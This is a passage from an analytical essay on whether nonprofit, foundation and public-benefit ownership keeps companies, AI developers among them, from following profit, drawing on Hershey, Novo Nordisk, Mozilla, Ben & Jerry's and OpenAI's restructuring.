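These studies partly support nonprofit control. If foundation-owned companies earn about as much as others, then a company can survive for decades without owners who want its profits. But the same result counts against the claim that nonprofit control keeps an AI company's incentives from tracking profit, because the simplest explanation for equal profits is that both groups of companies make similar decisions.

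A more encouraging explanation for equal profits could be that foundation-owned companies refuse some lucrative but harmful business and make up the loss elsewhere, for example because customers trust them more. In Schröder and Thomsen's data, the advantage in *q* was much larger in drugs and medical equipment, where buyers find it hard to judge quality. They also found lower labour costs per employee, which could mean that people accept less pay to work for a company with a purpose. Such savings could pay for a mission without reducing profits. However, earlier Danish research found higher wages at foundation-owned companies, and Draheim and Franke found that wages in Germany were about the same as at other companies.

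In a separate study, Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies score higher on environmental and social conduct. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* puts the difference at 7.7 to 8.3 points, for companies in 28 countries. These scores largely reflect policies and disclosures, many of which also please customers, regulators or investors. If the companies score higher and earn no less, the better conduct may have cost them nothing. In that case, the scores are evidence of different priorities or better reporting, but not of a willingness to give up profit.

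Researchers could separate these possibilities by measuring decisions instead of profits. Suppose they observed many decisions in which one option was more profitable and the other was better for the public, and estimated this equation:

chance of taking the profitable option = *a* + *b*π + *c*F + *d*(F × π)

Here π is the extra profit at stake, and F is 1 for a company under a foundation and 0 for any other. *b* measures how strongly an ordinary company responds to profit. *c* measures how much foundation control changes decisions when no extra profit is at stake, and *d* measures how much it changes the response to profit. If foundation control weakens that response, *d* should be negative.

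In an invented example, each extra $10 million in profit makes an ordinary company 5 percentage points more likely to launch a risky product. A foundation-owned company might be 20 points less likely to launch at any given profit, but still become 5 points more likely with each extra $10 million. It would have a real mission but respond to money as strongly as the ordinary company does. If each extra $10 million made it only 1 point more likely to launch, the foundation would have removed most of the effect of profit on the decision. Annual returns could look the same in either case.

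Most of the published studies estimate something closer to *c*, and for profits instead of decisions. A few come nearer to measuring a response:

- **Staff in a crisis.** Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies kept more of their employees after 2008. This would be a weaker response to lost profit. But the result rests on 197 observations and is only borderline significant, and the estimate is so large that it implies almost a doubling of staff relative to similar companies.
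- **Hiring and firing.** Draheim and Franke found that German foundation-owned companies used more labour than matched firms, but that their hiring and firing policy was about the same. This fits the theory that a mission works like a higher price, which changes the level of an activity and leaves the response alone.
- **Changes of management.** Thomsen and three colleagues found that foundation-owned companies replace managers less often, which may weaken the pressure to deliver quick profits. It could also mean that poor managers stay too long.

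Better tests would use events that change the profit at stake but not the harm, such as a new tariff, a swing in exchange rates or the expiry of a patent. Researchers could see whether foundation-owned companies adjust their prices, staff or product lines less than their rivals do. Prices in markets with little competition would be especially useful, since nonprofit health insurers seem to have held back from raising prices there. Offers that a foundation refused would also help, if someone recorded their value at the time.

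### Hershey

A charitable trust in Pennsylvania that supports a school for children from poor families controls the Hershey Company, the chocolate maker. In 2002 the trust had more than half of its assets in Hershey shares, and its trustees decided to sell the controlling stake to spread the money across other investments. Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on the news.

Many people in the town of Hershey feared that a buyer would close factories. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, got a court order that temporarily stopped the sale. The trustees then turned down a bid of about $12.5 billion from Wrigley, the chewing-gum company, and gave up on selling. The share price fell to $65.

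Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff examined these movements in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) using an event study, which compares a share's return after news with the return predicted from the wider market. The plan to sell raised Hershey's value by over 25 per cent more than expected, and cancelling the sale lowered it by nearly 12 per cent. Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. They took this as a measure of the value the company was losing under the trust's control.

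Hansmann and Thomsen object that this is one incident at one company, and that Hershey outperformed both its industry and the Dow Jones index over the four years around it. A takeover bid also raises the share price of most companies, including well-run ones, because buyers pay extra for control. If a buyer planned to save money by closing local factories, part of the shareholders' gain would have been a loss to the town.

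The trustees of the nonprofit trust that controlled Hershey wanted to sell the company because their duty was to the school, which would have benefited from the money. Residents and a public official seeking votes resisted the sale. The trust's control did not prevent later job losses. In 2007 Hershey announced that it would cut about 1,500 jobs and build a factory in Mexico.

### Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its control more forcefully in 2025. The share price of Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, had fallen by more than half in a year as the company lost customers to its American rival Eli Lilly. In May the company announced that its chief executive would leave, citing the market's challenges, the fall in the share price and the foundation's wishes. In September his successor announced 9,000 job cuts.

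In October the chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors said they would step down because they could not agree with the foundation about the board's future. They had proposed adding some new skills while keeping continuity, but the foundation wanted faster and more extensive change. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, took over as its chair in November. He said the old board had been too slow to recognise changes in the American market, where more patients were buying weight-loss drugs directly.

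These are the reasons an impatient investor would give, and they came after a steep fall in the share price. The foundation did not accuse the board of neglecting patients or science. The episode shows that a foundation with a controlling vote can respond to lost profit quickly and severely, so anyone who expects a nonprofit owner to be passive or gentle may be mistaken. It does not show that the foundation put money before its purpose, because selling more of an effective medicine can also serve a health mission.

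Insulin prices are clearer evidence of how the company behaves when profit and patients' interests conflict. Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls, raised and lowered them much as its ordinary rivals did. A 2021 US Senate Finance Committee report found that Novo Nordisk and the investor-owned drug company Sanofi had closely followed each other's increases in insulin list prices. In 2023, Novo Nordisk cut some of these prices by up to 75 per cent, about two weeks after Eli Lilly announced a similar cut and shortly before Sanofi did. A change in Medicaid's rules was about to make high list prices expensive for all three.

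### Mozilla

Novo Nordisk's foundation wants its company to prosper commercially and uses the money for other purposes. The Mozilla Foundation, whose mission is to keep the internet open and accessible to everyone, is closer to the socially oriented model. It owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser, so no outside shareholder can demand a dividend or a board seat.

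The pressure on Mozilla comes instead from a customer, Google, which pays to be the standard search engine in Firefox. In 2014 Mozilla switched to Yahoo in the United States, but ended that agreement three years later and went back to Google. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in 2025 that Firefox brings in about 90 per cent of the corporation's revenue and that about 85 per cent of this comes from Google.

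After a judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, the American government sought to ban it from paying browser makers to be their default search engine. Mozilla had argued for competition on the web for two decades, but it opposed the ban because, as its chief financial officer testified, losing the money could put it out of business. Its argument was a serious one, since the web would have fewer independent browsers if Firefox failed. But Mozilla's dependence on Google also gave it a strong reason to believe that argument.

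In September 2025 the judge allowed the payments to continue, but Google may no longer insist on exclusivity. He later limited such agreements to one year. Mozilla therefore kept its main source of income but has to renew the agreement more often. It has also sought other income, including from advertising, and in 2024 it bought a company that measures how well online adverts perform while protecting users' privacy.

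Mozilla has still passed up revenue. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, who became the corporation's chief executive in December 2025, told *The Verge* that stopping ad blockers from working in Firefox might bring in another $150 million but would feel "off-mission". That would be a large sum for an organisation with revenue of about $650 million in 2023. But many people use Firefox because it gives them this kind of control, and some would leave if it stopped, so the refusal may cost Mozilla less than he estimated. Mozilla can more freely turn down optional income than risk the payments it needs to survive.

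## Public benefit corporations and boards with a protected mission

Mozilla has no outside shareholders. A company that wants both shareholders and a mission often becomes a public benefit corporation, or PBC. Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies, introduced the form in 2013. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) reports that more than 6,000 PBCs had registered there by the end of 2024. They make up about 1 per cent of the corporations formed in the state over that period.

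### What Delaware law asks of directors

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may help workers or the public only if doing so also serves stockholders financially. PBC directors must also weigh the interests of people the company affects and at least one specific public benefit, which the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the charter to name. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so in the worked example, directors know only that *w* should be above zero.

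Few people can enforce this duty. Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, so only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance. They must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Chen and Mezzanotti give Anthropic's value in June 2026, before any listing, as $965 billion, which puts the 2 per cent threshold at about $19 billion. After a listing, a modest charity could own enough stock to sue. But most investors who own that much would gain if the company neglected its mission for profit, so they have little reason to sue.

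A stockholder who did sue would probably lose. The law treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning company stock does not normally count as a conflict of interest. A director with $10 million in shares could therefore vote against a safety measure that would lower the share price by 5 per cent, save herself $500,000, and still count as disinterested.

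The board must report to stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. It doesn't have to publish the report or hire an outside reviewer unless the company's rules require it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) conclude in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that a company could use the public benefit as a pretext while pursuing profit, and that the law would do little to stop it or even slow it down.

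Companies can also give up PBC status more easily than they used to. Under the original law, a company needed the approval of two-thirds of each class of stock to give up the status or change its stated benefit, according to Mondaq's *Public Benefit Corporations Open for Business in Delaware*. Delaware abolished this requirement in 2020, so the usual vote for amending a charter is now enough. Holders of 60 per cent of a company's only class of shares can now vote to drop the mission, which they could not have done before 2020. The legal scholars Fisch and Solomon ask what value the law still provides when shareholders can abandon the form so freely. A company can still write a higher threshold into its own charter if its founders want one.

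### A court ruling on the sale of control

When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its directors must try to get the best price reasonably available. Lawyers call this the *Revlon* rule, after a 1980s takeover case. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter as an example in the Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. He said Elon Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that the directors could not have refused him, even if they believed he would run the company badly.

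PBC directors have more freedom. In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery held for the first time, in *Drakes Landing*, that the *Revlon* rule does not apply to them, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and was running short of cash. Two of its lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its common stock, offered new money in return for the right to convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Full conversion would have given the lenders about 85 per cent of the company.

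Other stockholders sued the three independent directors who had approved the deal, arguing that they had not searched hard enough for a better one. The judge dismissed the case. The stockholders had complained only about money and never alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the public benefit or the other people affected. The judge left open whether courts might still apply some form of extra scrutiny when a PBC sells control.

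The ruling would help a board that wanted to turn down a rich but reckless bidder, though MPower's directors had instead accepted a rescue from their lenders. Cooley points out that they won because of a gap in the complaint, not because their records showed any balancing of interests. The ruling could also protect a board that sold control cheaply to an investor with no interest in the mission.

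### Permission without an incentive

PBC law lets directors put the public ahead of profit, but it gives them no personal reason to do so. Stockholders still elect them, and many directors own shares. More than thirty American states have passed similar laws, called constituency statutes, most of them in the 1980s and early 1990s. These statutes let directors consider employees, suppliers, local communities and others when deciding whether to sell a company. Supporters hoped that directors would use this power to protect people from harmful takeovers.

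Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, checked whether directors negotiated protections for employees when selling their companies. They read the sale agreements and stockholder documents for 110 sales of public companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019. Each sale was worth at least $50 million and fell under a constituency statute in one of 17 states. Private equity buyers have strong incentives to cut costs, so directors who cared about employees had good reason to ask for protection. The researchers also examined what happened after ten sales, and six were followed by layoffs, the loss of a headquarters or both.

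The directors had room to bargain. The median sale took almost six months from first contact to signing, and the price improved during negotiations in 78 per cent of cases.

| Group | What it got from the 110 sales |
|---|---|
| Stockholders | A median price 25 per cent above the earlier share price |
| Top executives, as a team | A median of $13.1 million through their shares and $8.1 million in other payments |
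| Non-executive directors, as a team | A median of $8.1 million through their shares and $1.0 million in other payments |
| Employees | No limit on dismissals in 97 per cent of sales |
| Customers | One promise, to keep to an existing privacy policy |
| Suppliers and creditors | Nothing |

In about two-thirds of the agreements, the buyer promised to maintain pay and benefits, typically for a year, for employees who stayed. But the buyer could usually dismiss those employees at any time, and 94 per cent of the agreements expressly prevented employees from enforcing such promises.

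Bebchuk and colleagues considered several explanations, including uncertainty about what the statutes allowed, and concluded that the most plausible was that directors had no incentive to protect other groups except where doing so served shareholders. Their sample contains only companies that were sold, so it would omit a board that refused a buyer to save jobs. The study also lacks a comparison with states that had no such statutes, although the protections were so rare that the statutes can hardly have added many.

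PBC directors have a duty to balance interests, while constituency statutes usually only permit directors to do so. A PBC has also chosen its mission, which may attract directors who believe in it. These differences could matter, but the duty is hard to enforce, and managers in the German experiment gave no more to charity when they read about a duty to stakeholders.

Weakening directors' duty to shareholders can also do harm. Chen and Mezzanotti cite a 2025 study by Bennett, Stulz and Wang, which found that when Nevada weakened this duty, the public companies affected became worse governed and invested less. That fits the older worry that managers who answer to nobody will do as they like.

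### Why venture capitalists invest in PBCs

Chen and Mezzanotti found that 11.2 per cent of PBC startups raised venture capital within three years of their founding, compared with 5.6 per cent of typical Delaware startups. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for industry, location and year, and when they left out investors that specialise in social impact. PBCs with venture capital raised similar amounts to other startups, and did at least as well when it came to a sale or stock-market listing. This suggests that investors don't expect PBCs to sacrifice a lot of profit, since they would otherwise avoid them or demand better terms.

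Investors seem to have accepted the form without reluctance. Of the startups that both converted to PBC status and raised venture capital, nearly 80 per cent converted after the first investment, when venture capitalists can usually veto such a change. In the earlier paper *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon found growing acceptance of PBCs as investments that can earn an acceptable return, and argued that PBC status may be a secondary factor in venture capitalists' decisions. They expected investment to stay concentrated in small, new companies for some time, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since become very large exceptions.

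Some investors care about the mission. Chen and Mezzanotti found that funds with stated social aims were more likely to back PBCs. Investment in PBCs fell in states that stopped public pension funds from considering anything except financial returns. A company that relies on such funding can therefore lose it when politics changes.

The results for exits are harder to reconcile with a mission that reduces profit. If these companies regularly turned down profitable opportunities, their investors should do worse on average, unless the mission attracted enough customers or talented staff to compensate. So PBC status probably costs the typical startup little in its early years. It may cost more later, when a company has enough market power or dangerous enough products for its mission to conflict with profit.

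### PBCs on the stock market

Nearly two dozen Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs) trade on public markets or plan to soon, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) studied all nineteen PBCs that were or had been listed, apart from shell companies created to make acquisitions. He matched each with twenty ordinary companies of similar size, from the same state, that had been listed for the same length of time. Some PBC charters had several provisions that reinforced the mission, some had none, and most fell in between.

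Companies with more experienced law firms were more likely to have such provisions. Dammann suggests that weak charters may therefore reflect lawyers' inexperience, and advises regulators not to tighten the rules too soon. But founders who wanted a strong commitment may have looked for lawyers who knew how to write one. In that case, the weak charters could reflect what other founders and their investors preferred.

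The best-known listed PBCs include the software company Veeva Systems, the insurer Lemonade, the eyewear company Warby Parker and the egg producer Vital Farms. Veeva was already listed when it converted in 2021, so established companies can adopt PBC status too. But these companies are a fairly easy test of whether a PBC will keep to its mission, because doing good is often part of what they sell. Vital Farms, for example, names the ethical treatment of animals as a public benefit and sells eggs from hens raised on pasture.

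Lemonade donates part of its revenue to social causes. Such donations leave less money for shareholders, but they need not change how a company does business. Suppose one plan would earn a profit of $100 million and a more responsible one $80 million. A company that gives away a tenth of its profit would keep $90 million from the first plan or $72 million from the second, so it would still choose the first, just as an ordinary company would.

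### Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had stronger protection than PBC status provides, because its owner could not choose most of the board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) gives a detailed account. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made progressive politics part of its identity. By 1999 its share price had fallen to about half its peak. The consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to an unusual division of power. Unilever would appoint the chief executive and control finances and operations, while a board of eleven would look after the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Nine of its members were independent directors who chose their own successors,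 and Unilever could not remove them.

For two decades the two sides kept their conflicts private. The company named ice cream flavours after progressive causes and gave money to charity. In 2008 the chief executive wanted to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the independent directors' later legal complaint, they objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. If their account is right, the board changed a business decision unrelated to marketing.

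The public fight began over sales in territory that Israel has controlled since 1967, including the West Bank. A local licensee, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The independent directors had insisted on this over Unilever's objections. Against the directors' wishes, the chief executive added a promise to the announcement that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the directors publicly disowned it. Israeli law made a partial withdrawal difficult, because a company selling in Israel could not refuse customers in the territories.

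At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities under laws against boycotting Israel. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever's shares. Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to expire, sued both companies. In June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to him the business in Israel and the territories, along with the rights to use the brand in Hebrew and Arabic, which allowed him to sell the ice cream indefinitely.

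The independent directors sued Unilever, and the two sides settled that December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million over two years to human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever rejected her choices, and an arbitrator upheld the first refusal. In November 2024 the directors sued again, also accusing Unilever of blocking their statements about Israel. Unilever denied the claims. In June 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying the trustees had resisted an audit.

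In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands into a separate listed company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Around the same time, Magnum limited independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board by January 2026. Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair, who would choose the other independent directors. The former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

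### Whether guardians do too much

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, because they need investors' money and employees' cooperation. Fried and Reiter see that danger too, but warn that guardians may also do too much. A mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for anyone to design pay that rewards guardians for achieving it, and investors often cannot dismiss them. Guardians may therefore cost investors a great deal and still set back the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". One of their examples is the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. They think the power of Anthropic's investors to end its trust reduces the risk of double trouble, but also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

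Two failures are a small sample. If half of all such arrangements eventually failed, two chosen at random would both fail a quarter of the time. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well elsewhere, and that those at Ben & Jerry's did well enough for two decades. Their definition also keeps the sample small by excluding Novo Nordisk and Hershey, because the missions of the bodies that control them largely agree with investors' interests, and Mozilla and Patagonia, because they have no outside investors. These exclusions make sense in a study of conflict, but they remove many of the structures that have lasted.

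The harm to investors is also difficult to measure. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value soon after the 2021 announcement, but it released disappointing results around the same time, and one news report attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. Its chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement the following year, after failing to buy a health business from the drug company GSK and after an activist investor arrived. The state pension funds sold because of the boycott, but nobody has separated the boycott's effect on the share price from that of the poor results.

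The independent directors got the reverse of what they wanted because Unilever had kept control of most of the business and used it to give Zinger permanent rights. The directors had enough power to start the dispute but not to decide it. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues from the case that a parent company with different motives can mistreat a mission-led subsidiary and that the law should restrain such parents. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors either misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. Stronger powers might have let the directors end the sales, but Unilever's investors would then have had less protection from the consequences.

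It is also debatable whether the boycott was part of the mission. Fried and Reiter say that the company had historically prioritized matters such as sustainable farming, philanthropy and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and that its articles required the mission to be nonpartisan. But the articles also referred to eliminating injustice in "local, national and international communities", which could cover a great deal. People who don't care about profit may still have their own causes, and a vague mission gives them room to pursue them. An AI company's guardians could likewise be indifferent to money and still be wrong about which decision is safest.

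The independent directors stood by their decision as its cost to Unilever rose, so they did not seem to be tracking profit. The business as a whole was more responsive to money. Unilever tolerated political flavours and apparently an unwanted factory, then overrode the directors when pension funds began to sell. This resembles the AI developer in the simple model, which kept to its mission only until the cost grew too large. To change that pattern, the Ben & Jerry's directors would have needed control over the assets that Unilever gave to Zinger and over the rules that Magnum later used to remove them.

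## OpenAI: from capped profit to a foundation with a large stake

OpenAI's nonprofit board began with control of the whole organization, unlike the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, who looked after a mission but controlled little of the business. Since 2015 OpenAI has used three arrangements in turn to avoid making decisions for profit: a charity with no shareholders, a cap on investors' returns, and a foundation that appoints the directors of a company with ordinary stock. It gave up the first two when it needed more money than they could attract.

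### A research charity that needed billions

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory. Early supporters, including Amazon Web Services and the investor Peter Thiel, together pledged $1 billion, according to Weiss. Nobody owned shares, so nobody would get rich if its inventions became valuable.

The charity spent $51 million in 2018, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The next year, OpenAI (2019) said it would need to invest billions in computing power and staff. In a talk published by STVP (2023), a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, Sutskever said it would be preferable in one sense for OpenAI to stay a nonprofit until it had completed its mission, but that the cost of data centres made this impractical. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft and other backers were unwilling to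 donate billions because they wanted a financial return.

OpenAI chose to build the largest models because its founders believed that they had to build advanced AI themselves to make sure it was beneficial. They therefore needed capital before any investor had asked them for a profit. A laboratory that only studied safety might have been able to run on donations.

Musk and the other founders also fought over who would control a for-profit company. In early 2018, Musk proposed taking a majority stake in one or folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The other founders refused, and Musk left the board.

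### What the profit cap limited

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a capped-profit company, which the nonprofit's board controlled. The company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Below that limit, an investor gained as much from each extra dollar of return as in any other startup. Someone who had put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, so a decision that raised their payout from $200 million to $300 million was worth the full $100 million to them. TechCrunch reported at the time that some people feared OpenAI would end up no different from other AI startups.

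A high cap still has a purpose. If investors made a hundred times their money, OpenAI's technology would probably be extremely powerful by then, and perhaps extremely dangerous. The cap would then remove investors' reason to push for more profit.

Other rules applied regardless of how much the company earned. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the mission first, even at the expense of their own stakes. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors received nothing.

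OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower caps. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post collecting public statements about the caps, OpenAI negotiated each one separately. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits". Weiss mentions a rumour that Microsoft's return on its $1 billion investment in 2019 was capped at 20 times the investment.

The post also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years and is about six times as high after ten. An investor still below the cap whose stake grew by less than 20 per cent a year would never reach it.

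The early caps may have come closer to taking effect. An investor who bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion would reach a cap of 100 times the investment when the company was worth $300 billion, assuming later share issues did not dilute the stake. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it finished its restructuring in October 2025. Weiss suggests that if investors pressed for that restructuring, as news outlets reported, the caps were probably low enough to matter to them.

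### Why investors resist a cap

Weiss argues that caps conflict with how venture capital works. Most startups fail, so a fund relies on a few very large successes to pay for the rest. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten startups and nine fail. If the tenth caps returns at five times the investment, the fund gets back at most $50 million of its $100 million. A cap of 100 times leaves room for a large profit. So a cap low enough to change an investor's incentives in ordinary circumstances may also make the investment unacceptable. A cap makes shares less attractive to employees for the same reason.

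A cap on investment returns also leaves investors free to profit in other ways. In 2023, 89.7 per cent of the money invested in generative AI startups came through deals that included corporate investors. Such investors often want early access to technology, or customers for their own products. In one survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11 per cent ranked financial returns above strategic aims. Microsoft, for example, could benefit from OpenAI's growth by selling it computing power, regardless of the cap on its investment returns.

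Weiss also shows that a cap can lead an investor to oppose safety measures. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and one investor owns half of it. A new safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million, because it costs more than it saves. On average, the feature adds $5 million.

| Cap on the investor's payout | Payout without the feature | Average payout with the feature |
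|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $50 million | $52.5 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | $47.5 million |
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |

With the middle cap, the investor shares the loss if the feature fails but gains nothing if it succeeds, so they have a financial reason to oppose it. This problem arises only with safety measures that are expected to pay for themselves. When a safety measure would reduce the company's value, a cap can only weaken an investor's objection. The lowest cap would work best because it leaves the investor indifferent, but it is also the hardest to get investors to accept.

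### The dismissal of Sam Altman

No investor had a vote on the nonprofit's board, and its directors owed their duty to the mission. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members used the board's greatest power and removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

The later accounts of the four directors who voted to remove Altman mostly concern his honesty. Helen Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in a 2025 deposition that he had written a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in 2024 that trust had broken down, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace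 of development or the company's finances.

Because the directors were not choosing between a safe delay and a profitable launch, the episode is better evidence of whether a mission guardian can use its power when people with a financial stake object. Weiss reports that Microsoft announced a new AI team for Altman to lead, and that some investors considered writing off their holdings. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Five days after dismissing Altman, the board took him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

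The employees had a financial reason to object. Investors were arranging to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft had also offered to hire employees who left and match their pay. This made their threat to leave more credible, because they could carry it out without losing their income. It also makes their motives harder to judge, since those loyal to Altman could sign without giving up much for him.

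Weiss gives an example of why even a guardian who cares only about society might give in to an investor. Suppose a safety feature would add 10 to the value of a startup's product for society, and an investor threatens to shut the company down unless it releases the product at once without the feature. If the product is worth 5 without the feature, the guardian releases it, because closing the company would achieve nothing. If the product would be harmful without it, with a value of minus 5, the guardian refuses and the company closes.

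OpenAI's directors were in a weaker position than this guardian. If they had held firm, Altman and most of the staff could have continued their work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit had any control. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Lost profit cannot sway a guardian that takes this view, but holding firm protects the public only if the work stops when the company does. Because the directors did not control the people who could rebuild OpenAI elsewhere, their formal control was probably enough for decisions the staff supported or did not mind, but too weak for one that nearly all of them opposed.

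### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation and give the nonprofit shares instead of control. Weiss writes that investors' expectations reportedly drove the plan, which would also have lifted the profit caps for at least some shareholders. The board that was supposed to guard the mission was considering giving up its control while the company was seeking more money.

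Opponents appealed to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. These officials oversee charities and can go to court to protect charitable assets. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The same month, AI researchers and legal scholars, including three Nobel laureates, sent both officials the first *Not For Private Gain* letter. Musk was also suing to stop the change.

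OpenAI revised the plan in May and agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. Ten days later, it still told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and planned changes. By October it had agreed on final terms with both states. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), acknowledged that talks with the two offices had led to several changes.

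The clearest effect of nonprofit status in OpenAI's history is that the company could not remove nonprofit control quietly, as Musk's xAI had done when it dropped its public-benefit status without an announcement. This was because OpenAI's assets belonged to a charity and public officials had a duty to protect them. But the protection came from outside the company and depended on those officials being willing to act.

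| Feature | Capped-profit company | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power | Full control | Shares in place of control | Appoints and removes all the company's directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Reportedly uncapped for at least some | Ordinary stock |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Everything above the caps | A "significant interest" in shares | 26 per cent, plus a right to more |
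| Duty in decisions about safety | Mission before investors | Balance of interests | Mission only |

### What OpenAI promised the two states

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most detailed terms. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The company needs the foundation's approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue new shares that carry a vote on directors. Only the foundation's board can decide to give up the special stock.

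The directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance the public benefit against stockholders' returns. But on safety and security, the memorandum requires OpenAI's directors to "consider only the Mission" and to ignore everything else, including whether stockholders would gain or lose money. In the worked example, this rule sets *w* to 1 for safety and security decisions. If directors followed it strictly, they would make the same decisions about safety whether $10 million or $10 billion was at stake.

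Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the April letter, called this rule the most important concession. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), it said the outcome was substantially better than the original plan but still contrary to the charitable mission.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, someone has to decide which questions concern safety and security. Stopping a dangerous model is clearly a safety question, but launching three months earlier, or spending less on testing than on sales, could look like an ordinary business choice. Second, the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity, and a director may sincerely believe that humanity benefits when OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals. That director would then approve many of the releases that a profit-seeker wants.

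The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. If the foundation and the company disagree about how much staff time, research and other support the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides.

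The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the company's board from October 2026.

California's attorney general must have 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or mission. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the state time to go to court. Neither side can end the agreement alone. The agreement is meant to protect ordinary citizens, but it gives them no right to sue.

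### The case for giving the foundation shares

OpenAI argues that the new structure serves the mission because conventional stock makes it easier for the company to raise money and compete for staff, and because the foundation can fund charitable work sooner. Taylor says the foundation now has a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". The foundation promised to start with $25 billion for health research and protection against AI's risks. OpenAI also says that independent financial advisers assisted the nonprofit's directors, who approved the terms unanimously.

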